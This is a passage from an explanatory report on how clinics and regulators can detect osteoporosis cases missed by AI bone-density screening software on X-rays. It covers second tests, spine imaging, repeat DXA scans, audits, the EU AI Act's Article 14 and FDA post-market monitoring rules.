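If each program finds 1,600 cases and 1,280 appear on both lists, the formula gives the correct total of 2,000. If the programs miss more of the same cases and 1,500 appear on both lists, it gives only 1,707, and the clinic would believe each program had a sensitivity of 94%. A second test should therefore use different information. A questionnaire about steroids, earlier fractures and family history is more independent of an X-ray than another program is, although age influences the results of both.

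As soon as the DXA results arrive, the clinic can count the cases that the first test missed and the second found. This count is a minimum because it excludes women whom both tests missed.

### Protecting the individual patient

Other safeguards protect patients even if the clinic never learns how often its device fails. The most basic is to assess the patient's fracture risk whatever the device reports, as directed in Rho's labelling. For an American woman of 65 or over, that means osteoporosis screening even if software has read ten of her X-rays without an alert.

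After a DXA scan, the doctor still needs the patient's history. Peel and Griffin warn that FRAX gives too little weight to vertebral fractures and high doses of steroids, even when the doctor enters a bone density. They want the specialist to adjust the estimate for these factors, and for falls and low bone density in the spine. This adjustment can protect a woman whose scan is falsely normal if her history points to a high risk. It does not reveal the error in the scan, and it does little for a woman with no risk factors.

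Spine imaging can reveal a missed case on the day of the scan. Many DXA machines can use a very low dose of radiation to take a side view of the spine that, in most patients, shows the vertebrae from the upper chest to the lower back. The picture is less sharp than an ordinary X-ray, so Peel and Griffin recommend further X-rays if it shows a mild fracture. They also want the report to mention any vertebrae that were not clearly visible. With this imaging, a woman with a T-score of −1.8 and an unrecognised osteoporotic fracture would leave with the correct diagnosis. If the clinic counted patients like her, whose density is above the threshold for osteoporosis, it would also learn how many cases it would have missed by relying on density alone.

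Measuring height costs almost nothing and may uncover a collapsed vertebra that caused no pain. A nurse can record height at each visit, which is more reliable than asking an older patient how tall she used to be. However, height loss can reveal the disease only after a bone has broken, and it can also result from a curved spine or worn discs. A loss of 4 cm or more is a reason to image the spine, even if a recent bone density result was normal.

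Repeat scans give the clinic another chance to find osteoporosis. Peel and Griffin advise setting the interval according to the patient's bone density, how quickly she is likely to lose bone and how precise the scanner is. They consider a repeat scan especially useful for an untreated patient whose density is close to the treatment threshold. A second scan may correct an error in positioning, but it will probably repeat an error caused by arthritis.

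It may also be impossible to tell whether the first result was wrong. Suppose a woman's spine T-score goes from −2.3 to −2.6 in three years, so she is now diagnosed with osteoporosis. With the reference values used earlier, her density has fallen by about 4.2%. That is less than 4.5%, which Peel and Griffin give as the smallest change that a clinic can distinguish from measurement error. The clinic therefore can't tell whether she has lost bone since the first scan or already had osteoporosis then.

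Evidence from breast screening suggests that doctors can sometimes identify patients who should return early. *Incidence, detection, and tumour stage of breast cancer* examined Italian women with negative mammograms, including some whose reports recommended an early repeat. At the next screen, doctors found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women in this early group, compared with 4.2 per 1,000 among women with an ordinary negative report. The early group returned after a median of 12 months instead of 25, so the difference in underlying risk was probably larger than the difference in these rates. But the higher rate is based on only 18 cancers, and 6.3% of the early group had an abnormal result at the next screen, compared with 3.2% of the others.

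A report can also prevent false reassurance by stating what a negative result does not rule out. For example, bone density software could report that it analysed a chest X-ray and raised no alert, that about half of unflagged patients in testing still had low bone density, and that the patient should have the usual assessment. Rho and OsteoSight send nothing for unflagged patients, so their manufacturers would have to change the software to add this message. Doctors might soon stop reading a message that came with every X-ray, but it would at least show them that the program had analysed the image.

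Peel and Griffin call for a comment on the reliability of each DXA measurement and a routine audit of 10% of reports. They say more than 90% of the audited reports should follow the clinic's protocol. The 10% audit resembles the American rule for smears, but it covers all kinds of reports, and an auditor could approve a well-written report without opening the image. The audit would reveal more missed disease if it required a second specialist to reanalyse the scans behind a random sample of "normal" and "osteopenia" reports.

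### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply these systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them remember that they may trust the results too readily. Providers must also enable them to understand the system's limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

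This requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this group includes most medical AI, because most such devices need outside assessment before sale. A device already on the market by that date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may affect some public hospitals.

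Article 14 could also become narrower before it takes effect. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows the Commission to limit several requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the necessary rules by 2 August 2027. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing.

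Even in its present form, Article 14 does not require anyone to test people with negative results. A doctor can be fully aware of automation bias and still have no way to find the women her software missed. A hospital might argue that it cannot monitor a screening device for unexpected performance without some information about its misses, but the article prescribes no method. The AI Act also requires monitoring of systems after sale, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists as in force with a grace period. Such monitoring could do more than awareness to reveal missed cases, but only if the data include people the software did not flag.

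In the United States, FDA rules already require manufacturers of Rho and similar software to have a plan for monitoring the device's performance in real use, detecting changes and identifying their causes. Manufacturers must also have procedures for telling users how well the device currently performs, and must follow the general rules on reporting harm and malfunctions. None of these rules expressly requires DXA scans of patients the software did not flag.

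The FDA approved Rho with a monitoring plan that, according to the agency's summary, tracks the share of X-rays flagged but includes no scans of people the software left unflagged. The duty to monitor "relevant performance characteristics" could be read to require such scans, since sensitivity is relevant and nobody can measure it without testing some negatives. As it stands, American law requires a laboratory to recheck one in ten negative smears, but a manufacturer of bone density software may monitor its product without scanning anyone it left unflagged.
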